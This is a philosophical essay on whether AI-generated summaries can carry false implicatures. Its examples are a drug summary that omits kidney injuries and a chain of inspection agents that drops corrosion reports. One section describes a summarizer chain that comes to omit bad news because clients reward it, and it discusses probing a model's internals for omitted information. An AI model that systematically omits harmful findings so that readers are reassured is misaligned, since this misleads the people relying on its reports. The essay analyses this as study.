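Williams and Bayne object that the make-believe account puts chatbots and calculators on the same level, since people could play make-believe with either. Mallory accepts that the important difference is how well each one serves as a prop. Williams and Bayne think that chatbots are closer to human speakers than calculators are in substance, not just in appearance.

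### Denying that the sentences mean anything

Mallory starts from the idea that chatbots' outputs are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue for this directly in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Many sentences can mean more than one thing, and they think the speaker's intentions determine which meaning applies. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, believes it is the flying kind of bat, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a sports bat and takes her to be talking about that, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her hearers naturally understood it differently.

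Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to every word, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages. Speakers attach their words to the conventions of English through beliefs and intentions, which may be implicit. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even implicit beliefs and intentions of this kind. They note that a model stores "bat" as the same series of numbers whether the text is about animals or cricket, so those numbers can't determine which kind of bat the word refers to.

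Stone and Stojnić describe the technology differently. In current language models, the numbers that represent a word change with its context as the model processes the text. A trained model represents "racket" one way near "tennis" and "serve" and another way near "din" and "banging", so it can distinguish the word's meanings even though the word may start with the same numbers every time. This weakens one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments, but they also argue that if people had always written the same sentences but meant wildly different things by them, a model trained on those sentences would turn out exactly the same. They conclude that models respond to patterns in text, not to what the text means.

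On this view, the sentence "Some patients had headaches" in the drug summary would not be true, because it wouldn't state anything. The summary therefore couldn't be an example of false implicature, which requires what is stated to be true. Strictly speaking, hallucinations couldn't be false statements either.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why the summary seems meaningful. Readers give it an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker of English wrote it. They should choose the interpretation most likely to give them true beliefs or knowledge, since there is no correct one. If a chatbot writes that a bat is a mammal and can fly, readers do better to take "bat" to mean the animal.

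The same advice applies to the kidney injuries missing from the summary. The patient is better off imagining a thorough writer if the program nearly always mentions serious side effects, and a careless one if it mentions them only 60% of the time.

### Meaningful sentences without a speaker

Stone and Stojnić defend the ordinary view that chatbots' sentences have their usual meanings. They set out three claims that can't all be true:

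- Chatbots' output is meaningful.
- Output is meaningful only if whatever produced it had communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that chatbots' output is meaningful. Cappelen and Dever reject the claim that chatbots have no communicative intentions. Stone and Stojnić reject the claim that meaningful output requires communicative intentions, whether it comes from chatbots or people.

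Their evidence comes largely from mistakes. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "rats". Her answer is false, not meaningless, and she loses the point. Or suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who carries out a test on a patient. The nurse can fairly say that she followed his instructions, although he never meant to give her any.

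In Stone and Stojnić's view, a word has its ordinary meaning if the speaker or system that produced it selected it from a stock of words learned from other people's use. Chatbots learn words from text that people wrote, so their words meet this condition. Stone and Stojnić compare chatbots to a chess program, whose moves are real chess moves even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

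This is a more convincing account of the drug summary. We need to be able to say that its two sentences are true and that a hallucinated one would be false, and a theory that makes this impossible gives up too much. Sita's case suggests that intentions sometimes matter when a word is ambiguous, but it doesn't show that only intentions can give a sentence meaning.

But Stone and Stojnić's account doesn't refute the argument that programs implicate nothing. They distinguish what a sentence means from what a chatbot means by it, and argue only that the sentences have meaning. In Grice's theory, an implicature is something a speaker means. The drug summary could therefore be true but misleading even if the program that wrote it implicated nothing.

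A system without communicative intentions could still convey an unstated message if the conventions of language carried it. Stone and Stojnić think that these conventions convey more than most philosophers suppose. In "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He has family there," they count the message that John's family explains his trip as part of what the sentences conventionally convey. If they are right, a chatbot could convey that message without intending to.

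The message about side effects doesn't seem to work like this. No rule of English links a sentence about headaches to the absence of kidney injuries, and the same sentences wouldn't suggest that absence under the heading "Common side effects". A convention about summaries might explain the message better. If every summary of a drug trial had to list serious harms, a summary that listed none would mean there were none, just as a blank box on some forms means "no". Readers may expect summaries to follow such a convention, but programs don't reliably follow it.

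Stone and Stojnić also imagine three chatbots that would produce identical conversations. The first relies on hidden human workers to write its replies, the second stitches together passages from existing texts, and the third is an ordinary neural network. On their account, the sentences mean the same in all three cases. But if all three produced the drug summary, they might differ in what they implicated. A hidden worker who knew about the kidney injuries and wanted the patient to think there were none would implicate something false, while a program that merely joined two retrieved sentences would not. The patient couldn't tell the difference, and her health would be equally at risk.

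### Whether a program can cooperate

Readers work out an implicature by presuming that the speaker is cooperative. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that present-day language models can't be cooperative. He says that cooperative speakers have "discursive respect" for each other, meaning that they give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation when deciding what to say, and act accordingly.

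Almotahari argues that when a shared activity depends on discursive respect, each side owes it to the other, because someone who accepts it without returning it is taking advantage. You owe a friend an explanation or an apology if you walk away while she is in the middle of a sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is responding. He concludes that the chatbot has no discursive respect for us, since otherwise we would have to return it. He compares people who feel they should be polite to chatbots with players who feel uneasy about hurting a virtual dog, though they know it isn't real.

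If he is right, the patient's reasoning starts from a false assumption. Almotahari remarks that we don't expect normal conversational implicatures from very young children, which he takes as a sign that Grice's cooperative principle doesn't apply to them. On this view, a patient who knew a program had written her summary would have no reason to assume its writer was cooperative.

Almotahari's argument is weakest where it moves from what we owe chatbots to what they can do. He suggests that we may owe them no respect because disrespect can't harm them. But something that nobody can harm might still reliably adjust its output to what a user wants to know. He would presumably answer that this isn't respect, because real respect would give the chatbot a claim on us. That seems a fair use of the word, but the patient needs the program to mention whatever would affect her decision, whether or not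 it respects her.

Almotahari allows that we may learn from language models as we learn from reliable clocks, which give us information without telling us anything in the way a person does. A summary could be useful to the patient in the same way. If a dependable program produced a summary that included no serious side effects, that would be good evidence that there were none, but she would not be entitled to treat the omission as a cooperative speaker's message.

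### Whether anything chose to leave the injuries out

Omissions raise a further difficulty. Stone and Stojnić can explain the meaning of "Some patients had headaches" through the history of its words, whatever produced the sentence. They can't explain the missing sentence about kidney injuries this way, because it has no words. In Grice's theory, an omission conveys something because the speaker could have mentioned a thing and didn't. If you come home to dead plants, you may wonder why the neighbour who had promised to water them didn't, but you don't wonder this about a stranger across town.

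A summarizing program may not resemble the neighbour. In the earlier example, chance determined whether a summary ended after the headaches or went on to the kidney injuries. The model's calculations up to that point were the same either way, so an intention in the model can't explain why one summary mentions the injuries and another doesn't.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye contrast this kind of randomness with a person's choice of words. Someone giving directions may hesitate between several wordings that all express the same thought. The possible continuations of the drug summary, however, would leave the patient with opposite beliefs.

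Randomness alone doesn't rule out choice. A doctor who tosses a coin to decide whether to mention the kidney injuries is still responsible for the result, because she had both options in mind and chose to use the coin. It is unclear whether anything in the model corresponds to having both options in mind. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness from sampling but doesn't resolve this, since the summary may still have ended for reasons unrelated to the kidney injuries.

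To check whether the model encoded the kidney injuries, researchers could start by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from the model's internal activity whether a trial report includes a serious side effect. They could then apply the probe at the point where the summary ends. If a reliable probe didn't detect the injuries, it would be hard to argue that the model chose to omit them. A positive result would show only that the information was available.

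To find out whether the information about the kidney injuries affected the summary, researchers would have to change the activity that represents it in the model. Williams and Bayne describe experiments by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of activity in two of Meta's LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted this activity, the models treated false statements as true and vice versa. Researchers could similarly strengthen whatever pattern represents the kidney injuries. If the summary then mentioned the injuries, the model had probably been using the information before, but not strongly enough to include it in a two-sentence summary.

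To show that the patient's beliefs mattered, researchers would also need to find out whether the model represents what its reader will conclude, and whether changing that representation changes what the summary leaves out. They could make the model represent the patient first as already knowing about the injuries, and then as relying entirely on the summary. If this affected whether the injuries appeared, the model would have something closer to a communicative intention than to a general tendency to summarize. If it made no difference, the patient's belief would look like a by-product of that tendency.

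A model might leave out the injuries to reassure the patient. On Grice's theory, this would be concealment rather than implicature unless the model also intended her to recognize that aim. Stone and Stojnić ask what this requirement could mean for a system that selects text by its expected score. Williams and Bayne note that it may be too demanding even for much ordinary conversation between adults, who often rely on cruder ways of keeping track of each other. If most human speakers also failed to meet the requirement, that would cast doubt on the requirement itself, and not only on whether machines can imply anything.

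Current evidence falls well short of settling the question. The experiments that Williams and Bayne cite date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers disagree about whether they show anything like belief. The experiments also concern how models treat statements or carry out tasks, not how models come to omit something from a summary. Asking a model why it omitted the injuries wouldn't help much, since its explanation may not reflect how it produced the summary.

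In some cases we don't need to look inside the model. If it never received the page about the kidney injuries, nothing in it could have been about those three patients. If anyone chose to leave them out, it was whoever decided what to give the model.

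## Whether the people and organizations behind the summary do the implying

Even if the program implied nothing, people and organizations had a part in the drug summary. Researchers wrote the trial report, a developer built the model, somebody asked for a summary and a hospital displayed it. If one of them meant the patient to conclude that nobody was seriously ill, the summary would carry a false implicature in Grice's full sense.

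### What each of them knew and intended

The researchers included the three kidney injuries in their report. They didn't know that a program would leave them out, and they never intended the message that the patient received. There is still some reason to ask whether they implied it, because Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, grouped machine summarizers with media such as telephones and printed books, which pass on someone else's message. The summarizers he described picked out whole sentences and tidied them up, whereas current language models write their own. But even if a summarizer is only a medium, the researchers didn't imply that the drug was harmless. If a bad phone line cuts off the end of "Some patients had headaches, and three had kidney injuries", the caller hasn't implied that there were only headaches.

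The developer knows that its model sometimes omits important facts but has never seen this summary. A developer can imply something through a system's message if it can foresee how readers will interpret it. Nickel imagines a system that writes to a patient after a cancer test, "We are sorry to deliver bad news", without mentioning cancer. The designer knows what the patient is waiting to hear and what she will conclude. Nickel also imagines a coffee retailer that pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops. Similarly, a drug manufacturer that paid for a summarizer that skips serious side effects would have misled the patient. But the developer of a general-purpose model does not decide to omit information about kidneys.

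If the patient requested the summary herself, she can't have implied anything to herself. But her doctor might have requested it and forwarded it to her. If he has read the trial report and hopes the two sentences will calm her, he implicates something he knows is false, even though he wrote neither sentence. If he has read only the summary, he may sincerely believe there were no serious side effects and mean her to believe it too, in which case he also implicates something false.

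If the hospital sends out summaries automatically, it's possible that nobody there has read this one. The hospital didn't know about the omission and didn't intend to say anything about kidneys, but it vouched for the summary to some extent by putting its name on it. The case for treating the hospital as the speaker depends on what the hospital committed itself to by vouching for the summary.

### Speaking through someone else

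In proxy speech, one party (the proxy) speaks on behalf of another (the principal). Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, gives the example of Barack Obama, who in March 2017 denied through his spokesman Kevin Lewis that he had ordered surveillance of any US citizen. The denial was Obama's even though Lewis spoke the words. Ludwig holds that proxy speech works only if the principal has authorized the proxy and the audience knows about the arrangement.

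A proxy can act for someone without detailed instructions. In Nickel's example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and leaves the details to her. If someone asks why she bought that flour, he is the one to answer. Nickel thinks a company can be answerable for a program's words in the same way, since he finds it absurd to hold a computer accountable for them. He accepts that sometimes nobody will be responsible unless law or custom assigns responsibility, and he warns that companies may exploit this. For example, an airline whose ticketing system missed a price rise might claim that the sales didn't reflect its intentions. A German court has rejected one company's defence that its chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026).

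Green and Michel explain how an organization could be behind a message that none of its staff composed. In their example, an automatic camera system sends a driver a letter stating that he drove at 100 km/h where the limit was 80, and that he owes 50 euros. The town was already committed to fining anyone who drove that fast, so the letter only applies the town's general rule to one driver. They doubt that such a simple system asserts anything itself, but they argue that a more sophisticated proxy could perform speech acts for its principal if it had communicative objectives and stayed within the principal's commitments. It wouldn't need the reflexive kind of intention that Grice requires.

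The drug summary doesn't fit this pattern as it stands. The town had a speeding rule before the camera caught anyone, but the hospital had not already committed to the claim that this drug has no serious side effects.

Williams and Bayne object to treating chatbots as proxies, partly because a general-purpose chatbot usually has no clear principal. If the patient pastes the trial report into ChatGPT herself, it is hard to believe that OpenAI has told her anything about the drug. The proxy account works better for an organization that has endorsed its program's output in advance, as the town did.

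Their other objection, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn, applies even then. A spokesman who reads out a script is only a conduit, but nobody gave the program a script about headaches. A spokesman who chooses his own words makes his own assertions about what his principal believes, so he has to understand them and be answerable for them. A program in that position would need the same abilities, and we looked for a principal because the program seemed to lack them.

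### The responsibility gap

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that proxy accounts fail even when there is an obvious company to blame. A responsibility gap arises when we would normally hold someone responsible for an event but nobody is a suitable candidate, usually because nobody could control or predict it. Löhr takes an example from Matthias, who introduced the idea in 2004. An elevator that learns from its building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. Critics reply that this is an accident, for which nobody has to be responsible.

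Löhr thinks this reply doesn't work for speech, because speech creates obligations to particular people. If someone tells you that the bank is open on Sundays, she owes it to you, not to the whole community, to have good grounds for saying so.

Löhr imagines Alexa 2.0, a household assistant that keeps learning from its owner and may need a year to adapt. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes him an apology, because Alexa was only its proxy. In a second case, Alexa tells him that the sun is shining when it isn't, or fails to turn on the oven at six as he asked. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong, since making mistakes is part of how the device learns. Amazon had no control over the particular error and can't explain it. Löhr concludes that what Alexa seems to owe its owner can differ from what Amazon owes him, so Amazon can't take over all of Alexa's obligations.

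Löhr therefore sees two options. If nobody can bear the obligations, chatbots make no statements or promises at all, and he thinks we then have no language to describe what they do. Otherwise, we have to broaden our notion of responsibility so that it applies to chatbots themselves, which is the option he prefers.

The first option isn't as bad as he suggests. On Stone and Stojnić's account, we can describe the drug summary as two true English sentences without deciding whether anybody asserted them. Broadening responsibility, by contrast, would do little for the patient. She needs somebody who can correct the summary and change her treatment, and calling the program responsible doesn't enable it to do either.

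The argument is weakest where it moves from Amazon's lack of control over individual messages to its lack of responsibility for them. Alexa's mistakes are excusable because it is still learning from its owner, but a hospital can use a summarizer that doesn't change between patients. The hospital could test the summarizer on a thousand trial reports first and learn roughly how often it leaves out a serious side effect, even if the hospital couldn't predict whether a particular summary would omit one. Löhr himself accepts that Amazon is liable for a defective product, including one that keeps making mistakes after it should have learned.

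### Vouching for a practice

The best reply to Löhr is that a company can vouch for a practice of summarizing without intending each message. A railway's departure board may update automatically, so that no employee intends to tell a passenger that the 9.15 is running. If the board fails to show a cancellation, she can still complain to the railway, because it put the board there for passengers to rely on. The railway's obligation is to particular people, as Löhr requires. Ludwig describes speakers as giving their audience permission to rely on what they assert, and the railway gives passengers that permission in advance for a series of messages.

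People can also say in advance what their silence will mean. Suppose a woman driving home through snow tells her father, "If I don't ring by nine, I've arrived." At nine she is stuck in a drift with a dead phone. Her father follows the rule she gave him and concludes that she is safe, although she did not intend to send him that message at nine.

A hospital could give patients a similar rule by promising, "Our summaries mention every serious side effect in the report." Together with the two-sentence summary, this promise entails that the report contained none. The patient wouldn't have to guess what anyone intended, and the hospital would have committed itself to something false even though nobody there knew about the kidney injuries. Because the message is entailed, it would be closer to something the hospital said than to something it implicated.

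Most hospitals would presumably promise less. If the hospital guarantees only that the report supports every sentence in the summary, the drug summary meets the guarantee. If it puts its logo on the summary and makes no promise, patients can reasonably expect it to have taken some care over omissions, but how much is unclear. A warning that summaries can miss things would weaken the commitment but might not remove it. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, points out that it would be odd for a general disclaimer to cancel the whole duty of a person who gives detailed medical advice for a fee.

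So vouching can explain why the hospital is accountable to the patient. But it makes the hospital the source of an implicature only if the hospital also wanted patients to find omissions reassuring, or was at least willing to let them.

### Twelve inspections and three rounds of summarizing

A speaker is harder to identify when several programs handle the same information. In an invented example, twelve software agents inspect twelve fuel depots for a company. Two report corrosion in a storage tank, and most report that the fence needs painting. One program summarizes the reports in three batches of four, a second combines the summaries, and a third shortens the result to two sentences for the safety manager: "Agents inspected all twelve sites. Most of the fences need painting."

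Both sentences are true. Suppose that each round of summarizing keeps a minority finding, such as corrosion at one site, with probability 0.7. The finding then reaches the manager with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. If what happens to one corrosion report doesn't affect the other, the possible outcomes are:

| What the manager learns | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both sites have corrosion | 0.343² | 12% |
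| One site has corrosion | 2 × 0.343 × 0.657 | 45% |
| Nothing about corrosion | 0.657² | 43% |

The assumption of independence probably understates the risk of losing both reports, since a program that drops one corrosion report as atypical may well drop the other for the same reason. If the program always kept or dropped both together, the manager would hear nothing about corrosion 66% of the time.

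Every agent reported truthfully, and none deliberately hid anything. A developer who tested only one round might accept a 70% chance that it keeps a finding. But for a finding to have a 95% chance of getting through all three rounds, each round would have to keep it just over 98% of the time.

The manager may not know how many rounds there were. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that two sites have corrosion and an 80% chance that none do. If she believes that a single program with a 70% retention rate read all the reports, she will expect to hear about at least one of two corroded sites 91% of the time. If the summary mentions no corrosion, her estimate then falls to about 2.2%. With three rounds, she would hear about at least one only 57% of the time, so her estimate should fall only to 9.7%.

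### Whether a group misled the manager

The summary is misleading, but whether anybody misled the manager depends partly on what it takes for a group to assert something.

In *What are Group Speech Acts?*, Ludwig distinguishes collective speech acts, such as singing "Happy Birthday", from group proxy speech acts, in which a group such as a corporation speaks through a spokesperson. People who sing together each mean to play a part in something they are all doing. Nothing in the example suggests that the three programs share such a purpose. The first program might have no information about the manager.

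The company could still have spoken through the last program if it had authorized that program to report to the manager. The company would then have asserted that agents inspected the sites and that most of the fences need painting, even if no employee had thought about either sentence. This is possible only if a group can assert something that none of its members asserts. If a group's assertions are only the combined assertions of its members, the company has told the manager nothing.

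But asserting two true sentences isn't lying. On a demanding account of group lying, modelled on lies told by individuals, a group lies only if it states something it believes to be false and intends to deceive. The company did neither. It had the two corrosion reports in its files, so it might in some sense have known about the corrosion, but it had no plan to hide this from the manager.

Suppose, though, that engineers had warned the directors that the chain loses both findings in 43% of such cases, and the directors had kept using it. The directors still wouldn't know about these two tanks. But if they knew that managers took an omission as a sign that the tanks were sound, they would be allowing an inference they had reason to distrust. This comes close to Grice's weaker condition, under which a speaker is at least willing to let the hearer draw the conclusion.

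### Deception without intention

Biologists describe some animals as deceptive without attributing intentions to them. Females of some *Photuris* fireflies imitate the flashes of females of other species, then eat the males that approach. The flashes make males behave as if a mate were present, and the predator benefits. Applied to people, this approach counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs from which something benefits. A stricter version also requires that the benefit help explain why the signal persists.

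The chain clearly produces a signal, because the manager acts on the summary. When two sites have corrosion, 43% of summaries don't mention it at all and can leave her with a false belief. The errors are also systematic in that every one is reassuring, since in this example the programs can lose corrosion reports but never invent them. Yet if her initial estimate is right, about 90% of the summaries that don't mention corrosion will come from companies or inspections where there was none. That record gives her a reason to keep trusting them, but it doesn't rule out deception, since fireflies' flashes can also be genuine.

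The missing condition is benefit, since a company that owns the tanks gains nothing from a leak that its manager could have prevented. But suppose a contractor runs the chain and sells the summaries to clients who dislike bad news. The contractor tries several versions and keeps whichever wins the most renewals. Those turn out to be versions that omit corrosion, although nobody there knows why clients prefer them. The omissions now benefit the contractor, and the benefit helps explain why they continue. With the same 0.343 survival rate, the chain would meet even the stricter conditions.

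Green and Michel discuss cars that Volkswagen's engineers designed to mask their exhaust emissions when the cars detected a test. They don't claim that the cars lied. The contractor's chain could produce a similarly false impression without anyone designing it to. Kordzadeh's definition of deception requires only a systematic mismatch between source and summary, so it would cover the chain whether or not anyone benefited.

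None of this makes the chain's message an implicature. Unlike a firefly that approaches a false signal, the manager may work out what a cooperative speaker would have told her, but her reasoning doesn't give the company or its programs the intention that Grice's theory requires.

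## Whether the reader's inference should settle what was conveyed

The depot manager and the patient both inferred something that nobody may have meant to convey. Perhaps the summaries didn't convey it. Or perhaps Grice's theory is wrong to tie what is conveyed to the speaker's intentions, and what a summary conveys depends on its readers. If most patients who read the two sentences believed that the drug had no serious side effects, it would be strange for the hospital to reply that the summary hadn't conveyed this because nobody intended it to.

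But readers also make mistakes. If a summary conveyed whatever its readers inferred, nobody could misread it. An account based on readers' inferences has to explain the patient's case and still allow for mistaken inferences.

### Letters that reach the wrong people

Saul (2002), in *Speaker Meaning, What is Said, and What is Implicated*, uses variations on Grice's reference letter to separate what the writer means from what the reader understands. In one, a professor wants to warn a philosophy department that Fred is a poor philosopher and a petty thief, but without stating it outright. She writes only that he is a good typist. She doesn't know that Fred has applied for a job as a typist. His prospective employers learn just what they wanted to know, so they have no reason to look for a hidden message.

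Under Grice's conditions, the professor has not implicated that Fred is a bad philosopher, because her readers don't need to suppose that she thinks so. She has only tried to. Saul calls this an utterer-implicature, which is roughly what a speaker is trying to implicate.

Saul's opposite case involves Felix, an excellent philosopher. The professor thinks he wants a typing job, so she praises his typing and punctuality. The letter goes to a philosophy department, which concludes that he must be bad at philosophy. The department's conclusion is an audience-implicature, which is what an audience takes a speaker to be implicating.

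Conversational implicature proper differs from both and can exist even if the audience misses it. Another letter lists Wesley's main virtues as a philosopher: punctuality, an attractive choice of fonts and an encyclopaedic knowledge of illegal drugs. The committee skims it and takes it for a recommendation. Saul holds that the professor still implicated that Wesley was no good, because her letter made sense only on that assumption, which the committee could have worked out.

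The drug summary is most like Felix's letter. In both, the reader of a few true statements expects them to cover more than they do. By Saul's definitions, the patient's belief that there was nothing worse than a headache looks like an audience-implicature but not a conversational implicature.

The summary may not meet even Saul's definition, which requires the audience to believe that the speaker thinks the audience can work out the message. A patient who knows that a program wrote the summary may not believe that it has any thoughts about her. Kasmirli (2016), in *Conversational Implicature*, finds the requirement too demanding even for human conversation. When she offers her five-year-old son "some of the sweets", he can tell that she isn't offering him all of them, but she doubts that he has beliefs about her beliefs about what he can work out.

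Kasmirli suggests a weaker notion, under which it is enough for the hearer to believe that the words indirectly convey the message. The patient's inference meets this condition, but so does every misreading. The notion therefore describes what she took from the summary without settling whether she was right to infer it.

### Making a message available

Saul keeps conversational implicature separate because she thinks Grice meant it to be a normative notion. Suppose the committee hires Wesley and then complains. It wouldn't help the professor to say that she had tried to warn them, because a sufficiently confused writer could try to implicate anything, even that Wesley was Elvis. Her better defence is that she met her responsibilities as a writer by making the warning available to any careful reader.

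On this reading, an implicature is what the audience is entitled to infer, whether or not they infer it, so there could be implicatures that nobody meant. Bianchi writes in *Writing Letters in the Age of Grice* that the philosopher Marina Sbisà accepts such implicatures. For Sbisà, an implicature is something the speaker ought to accept given her words, so a speaker can be wrong about what her own text implies. Sbisà makes an exception when attributing the intention to the speaker would be absurd or contradictory.

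The result depends on how we apply that exception to programs. If it is absurd to attribute any communicative intention to a program, then none of its summaries carry implicatures, even on Sbisà's view. If we ask only whether someone writing such a summary could sensibly have meant the message, then the exception doesn't apply to the drug summary, since many writers would want to tell patients that a drug is safe.

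Kasmirli describes an unmeant implicature that arises from an omission. Donald phones his colleague Rita to ask about Omar, a former student of hers who has applied for a job in Donald's department. Rita thinks Omar is an excellent philosopher, but she is so keen to describe his kindness and voluntary work that she forgets to mention philosophy. Donald concludes that Omar is no good at it and rejects him.

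Grice's definition doesn't count this as an implicature, because Rita had no idea that Donald would draw the conclusion. Kasmirli thinks most people would say that she, or at least her words, had implied it. She therefore revises the definition to leave out the speaker's beliefs about the audience:

- To see the speaker as cooperative, one has to suppose that she thinks *q*.
- A typical audience would be able to work this out.

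She includes the typical audience because of a professor's letter about another student, Dido. The letter is full of praise but ends by stressing that Dido is a biscuit. The professor hopes this will show that the praise is unreliable. There may be no other way to make sense of the remark, but it only baffles the committee, so the professor can hardly claim to have warned them.

Kasmirli says that the utterance implicates *q* when both conditions hold, but that the speaker implicates it only if she also means it. So Rita's words implicated that Omar was a poor philosopher, though Rita herself did not. Rita may still be to blame, because she failed to consider how Donald would understand her.

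On this view, the summary in the drug case implicates that nothing worse than a headache occurred, but the program does not. The view is appealing because it avoids any claim about what goes on inside the program. But a program can't be blamed for neglect as Rita can, so we have to look elsewhere for someone who should have thought about the patient.

### Bianchi's objection

Bianchi denies that there are unmeant implicatures. She takes Grice's three conditions to classify implicatures, not to create them. In his theory, to implicate something is to mean it, and Rita can't have meant something she didn't intend to convey.

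Bianchi also uses Felix's letter to argue against the normative reading. The philosophy department seemed fully justified in concluding that Felix was a poor philosopher, since a professor who knew him well had written only about typing. If a justified inference were enough, the letter should have carried that implicature. Yet Saul classes it as a mere audience-implicature, as though she too were reluctant to attribute to people things they didn't mean.

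A defender of unmeant implicatures could answer that the department was not the letter's audience. Kasmirli later defines a typical audience as competent people to whom the speaker might have addressed those words, and the professor was writing to someone who needed a typist. But this answer is hard to apply to summaries, because someone who tells a program only to "summarize this report" hasn't identified an audience. The same two sentences may go to a statistician who wants only the blood-pressure figure or to a patient, who becomes their audience when someone passes them to her.

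Bianchi gives the audience a limited role. An intended message counts as an implicature only if the speaker has made it available, so that the audience could normally work it out from the circumstances, the surrounding text and what they already know. She agrees with Saul that the professor implicated that Wesley was no good, even though communication failed because the committee didn't notice. For Bianchi, an audience can't create an implicature by drawing an inference.

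Much of this dispute is about the word "implicature". Both sides can agree that Donald had good reason for his conclusion, that Rita didn't mean it, and that Omar lost out on a job because of it. On Bianchi's view, the patient has drawn a reasonable but false inference from a true summary, while on Kasmirli's revised conditions, the summary has a false implicature. Bianchi's view is closer to Grice's, but either way we need to know which inferences are reasonable.

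### A standard that depends on the writer

Kasmirli then argues that the normative reading can't supply a standard independent of the speaker, because how much information counts as enough depends on who is giving it. Suppose a hiring committee receives a one-sentence letter saying that Rebecca is a good philosopher and that the writer recommends her. The committee will take the letter at face value if it comes from a professor who never writes more than a few words, but will suspect that something is wrong if it comes from one who usually writes several pages.

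A two-sentence summary from a doctor who normally writes a page might make the patient wonder what had happened, but it wouldn't if it came from a program that always writes two sentences.

Readers also need background assumptions, and Kasmirli doubts that we can choose them without considering the speaker. When Don asks whether a senator took a bribe, Ellie replies, "Well, he's a Republican." Whether she has implied that he is guilty or innocent depends on what she and Don assume about Republicans.

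Kasmirli concludes that the right assumptions for working out an implicature are the ones the speaker intends the hearer to use. True assumptions can give the wrong result. Kasmirli imagines someone saying of a friend, "She's not Einstein," in a world where Einstein was secretly dim and somebody else did his work. On the true assumptions, the remark would imply that the friend is clever, but nobody would take it that way. We can't rely on whatever the community believes either, because communities disagree, as they do about Republicans. The speaker's intentions therefore settle part of what an audience is entitled to infer, even on a theory that was supposed to do without them.

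This makes it hard to apply the normative reading to machines. If a program doesn't intend its readers to assume anything, nothing about the program itself determines how thorough the patient should assume it to be. Suppose it mentions serious side effects only 60% of the time. The Einstein example suggests that this rate can't determine what the summary conveys as long as nobody knows it. Once the hospital has tested the program and told its patients the result, the same two sentences may convey less.

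The hospital's intentions could fill part of the gap. By presenting the summaries as reliable, it invites patients to assume the summarizer is thorough. A patient who pastes the report into a general-purpose chatbot has less reason to assume this, since the chatbot's developer may have said nothing about medical summaries.

Kasmirli's own solution is to drop the requirement that readers be able to derive an implicature from Grice's principles. On her final account, an utterance implicates whatever unstated message a typical audience would judge the speaker to intend. The audience can use tone of voice, the speaker's habits or anything else that helps. Rita's case still counts as an unmeant implicature, because she appeared to intend what Donald inferred.

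The account has an odd result for machine-written text. If the summary doesn't identify its author, a typical patient may assume that a doctor wrote it and meant to reassure her, so it implicates that the drug has no serious side effects. If it is labeled as written by a program, and typical patients don't believe that programs mean anything, it implicates nothing. Yet patients might find the two versions almost equally reassuring, because they can rely on a program as they rely on a thermometer. Apparent intention therefore explains Rita's case better than the patients'.

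### Three ways of relying on readers

There are at least three ways to let readers settle what a summary conveys. On the actual-reader view, it conveys to each reader whatever that reader infers. On the reasonable-reader view, it conveys what a sensible person in the reader's position would infer. On the convention view, it conveys whatever the established practice for that kind of text licenses, no matter who is reading.

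We can compare them by giving the drug summary to three more people. A suspicious reader believes that hospitals hide bad news, and concludes from the summary's brevity that patients died. A careless reader skims it, sees "lowered" and "headaches", and concludes that the drug relieves headaches. An informed reader knows that the program often omits serious side effects, so she concludes nothing about them.

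In the table, "all clear" means that nobody in the trial suffered anything worse than a headache. The convention column assumes that summaries of drug trials conventionally mention every serious side effect. The last column assumes that nobody involved meant to convey anything about unmentioned side effects.

| Reader | Actual-reader view | Reasonable-reader view | Convention view | Intention-based view |
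|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | All clear | All clear | All clear | Nothing unstated |
| Suspicious reader | Patients died | All clear | All clear | Nothing unstated |
| Careless reader | The drug relieves headaches | All clear | All clear | Nothing unstated |
| Informed reader | Nothing about serious side effects | Depends on how many others know what she knows | All clear | Nothing unstated |

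The suspicious reader is sometimes reasonable. If the drug's manufacturer had supplied the summary, a sensible person might well wonder what it left out. But nothing in the two sentences supports the conclusion that patients died.

The informed reader is harder to classify. In one of Saul's reference letters, the professor writes about Cedric's typing to convey that he is a poor philosopher, which he is. But the committee has heard a false rumour that she disapproves of references and always fills them with irrelevant remarks, so it draws no conclusion. Saul holds that the professor implicates nothing, because Grice's definition requires the audience to presume that she is cooperative. By that standard, the drug summary would carry no implicature for the informed reader, because of the program's poor reputation.

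Kasmirli rejects that part of Grice's definition, since a message can be available to somebody who does nothing to pick it up. She adds that Donald might have realized that Rita was carried away, and so recognized what her words implied without believing that she meant it. The informed reader may likewise see that the summary makes the drug sound harmless without believing that it is. If so, what the summary conveys differs from what she should conclude. This suggests that a program's poor record weakens the evidence that silence provides before it changes what a summary conveys. The message would disappear only when most readers stopped expecting summaries to mention serious side effects.

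### If readers could never misunderstand

As the table shows, the actual-reader view wrongly makes the careless reader right about what the summary conveyed, even though she misread it. It also implies that the same two sentences conveyed both that patients died and that nobody was seriously ill. A supporter could reply that the sentences conveyed different things to different readers. But then we could not distinguish a misleading summary from a good one that somebody had misread, and a developer could not tell which summaries to fix.

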